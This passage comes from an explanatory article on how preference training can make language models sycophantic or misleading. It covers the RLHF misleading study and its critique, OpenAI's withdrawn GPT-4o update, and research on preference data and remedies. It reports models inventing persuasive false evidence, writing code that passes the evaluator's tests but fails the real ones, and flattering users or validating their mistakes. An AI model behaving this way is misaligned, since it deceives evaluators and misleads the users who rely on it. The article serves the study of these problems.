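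Approval includes both the right and the wrong answers that people accept. About half of the answers to the questions were wrong. If people accept 70.2% of those wrong answers instead of 46.7%, approval rises by about 12 points even if the model gets nothing more right, which is enough to account for the whole gain of 9.4 points. A developer who saw only the approval figures would conclude that the model had improved.

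The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they were not being lazy. The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently and to invent more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read. One of its programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, even though it failed the evaluator's first test.

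In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the question-answering experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward models did not receive the passages. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not identify correct answers, so training could reward only persuasiveness. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

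Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything. Chandna and colleagues replied that the original paper never mentions this.

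The critique covers one of the three set-ups and includes no repeat of the tests with human evaluators. One result still holds: people accepted more wrong answers after this training. Approval can therefore rise even when answers do not improve. But the experiment is poor evidence that this happens in ordinary preference training, where the reward model usually has the information needed to judge an answer.

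### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A model can win people's approval more easily by agreeing with them than by inventing evidence. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with or flatters a user who needs correcting. Chandna and colleagues accept that commercial systems have learned to mislead, but attribute this to training on users' reactions rather than those of hired annotators.

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

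The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the button-based reward from that of the other changes, which included the use of memory.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and none of the company's tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' judgment and launched the model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy.

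Later experiments suggest that a trial with users could miss the problem because people may trust a less trustworthy model more. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 AI models on posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time, according to KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026). The researchers then had more than 2,400 people talk to sycophantic or less agreeable chatbots. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that people found the sycophantic ones more trustworthy, and became more convinced that they themselves were right and less inclined to apologise.

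### Does preference data teach sycophancy?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. The same formula describes the Diplomacy agents that stayed close to human play.

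Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, β is 1, and agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting the user earns 0. Training multiplies the 0.20 for agreeing by 2.72, which gives 0.54, and leaves the 0.80 for correcting unchanged. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the model agrees 40% of the time. A model that starts at 1% rises only to 2.7%, so training has little effect on a model that is already confident of the facts. If correction earned the higher reward, the same training would reduce sycophancy.

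Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score answers higher when they agree with a user's mistaken belief or when they correct it. For each question, the models scored 64 answers of each kind. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

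Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the source in three sets of human preferences, using a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user. In HH, the dataset that Li and colleagues used, people preferred the response that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose preferences came from five countries.

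Much of this preference is reasonable, because the user is often right. In HH, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. But in Chatbot Arena, the gap for such invalid claims was 23.4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people do not generally prefer flattery, though the justified agreement in the data might still teach a model that agreeing is rewarded. They did not test this by training models on the data.

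They also tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Without information about the user, the models agreed inappropriately 0.18% to 47.88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a short user profile just before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Because the profiles were synthetic, these figures show how sensitive the models are to user information, not how often real users encounter the problem.

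### Remedies and how to measure them

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would keep the model at 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model trained for reward may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

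OpenAI has reported larger effects in its products. After the failed update, it added sycophancy tests to its launch process, and its system card for GPT-5 lists less sycophancy among the model's main improvements. On OpenAI's test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

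Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't eliminate sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 desirable qualities that they considered likely to encourage sycophancy, and had a language model write marking criteria for them. The criteria for "supportiveness" rewarded responses that validate the user's views. They then trained small models with these criteria and with criteria for the opposite qualities. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and the gap was still growing when training ended.

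Sycophancy scores also depend on how researchers measure them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that most tests never ask people whether they find a response sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) addresses this with a questionnaire developed with 877 people who rated chatbot conversations. Chatbots that scored high for sycophancy also tended to seem more empathetic, so reducing sycophancy may also make them seem less empathetic. How researchers access a model matters too. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers from chat apps with answers from developer interfaces, and a test run through one may not reflect what people see in the other.
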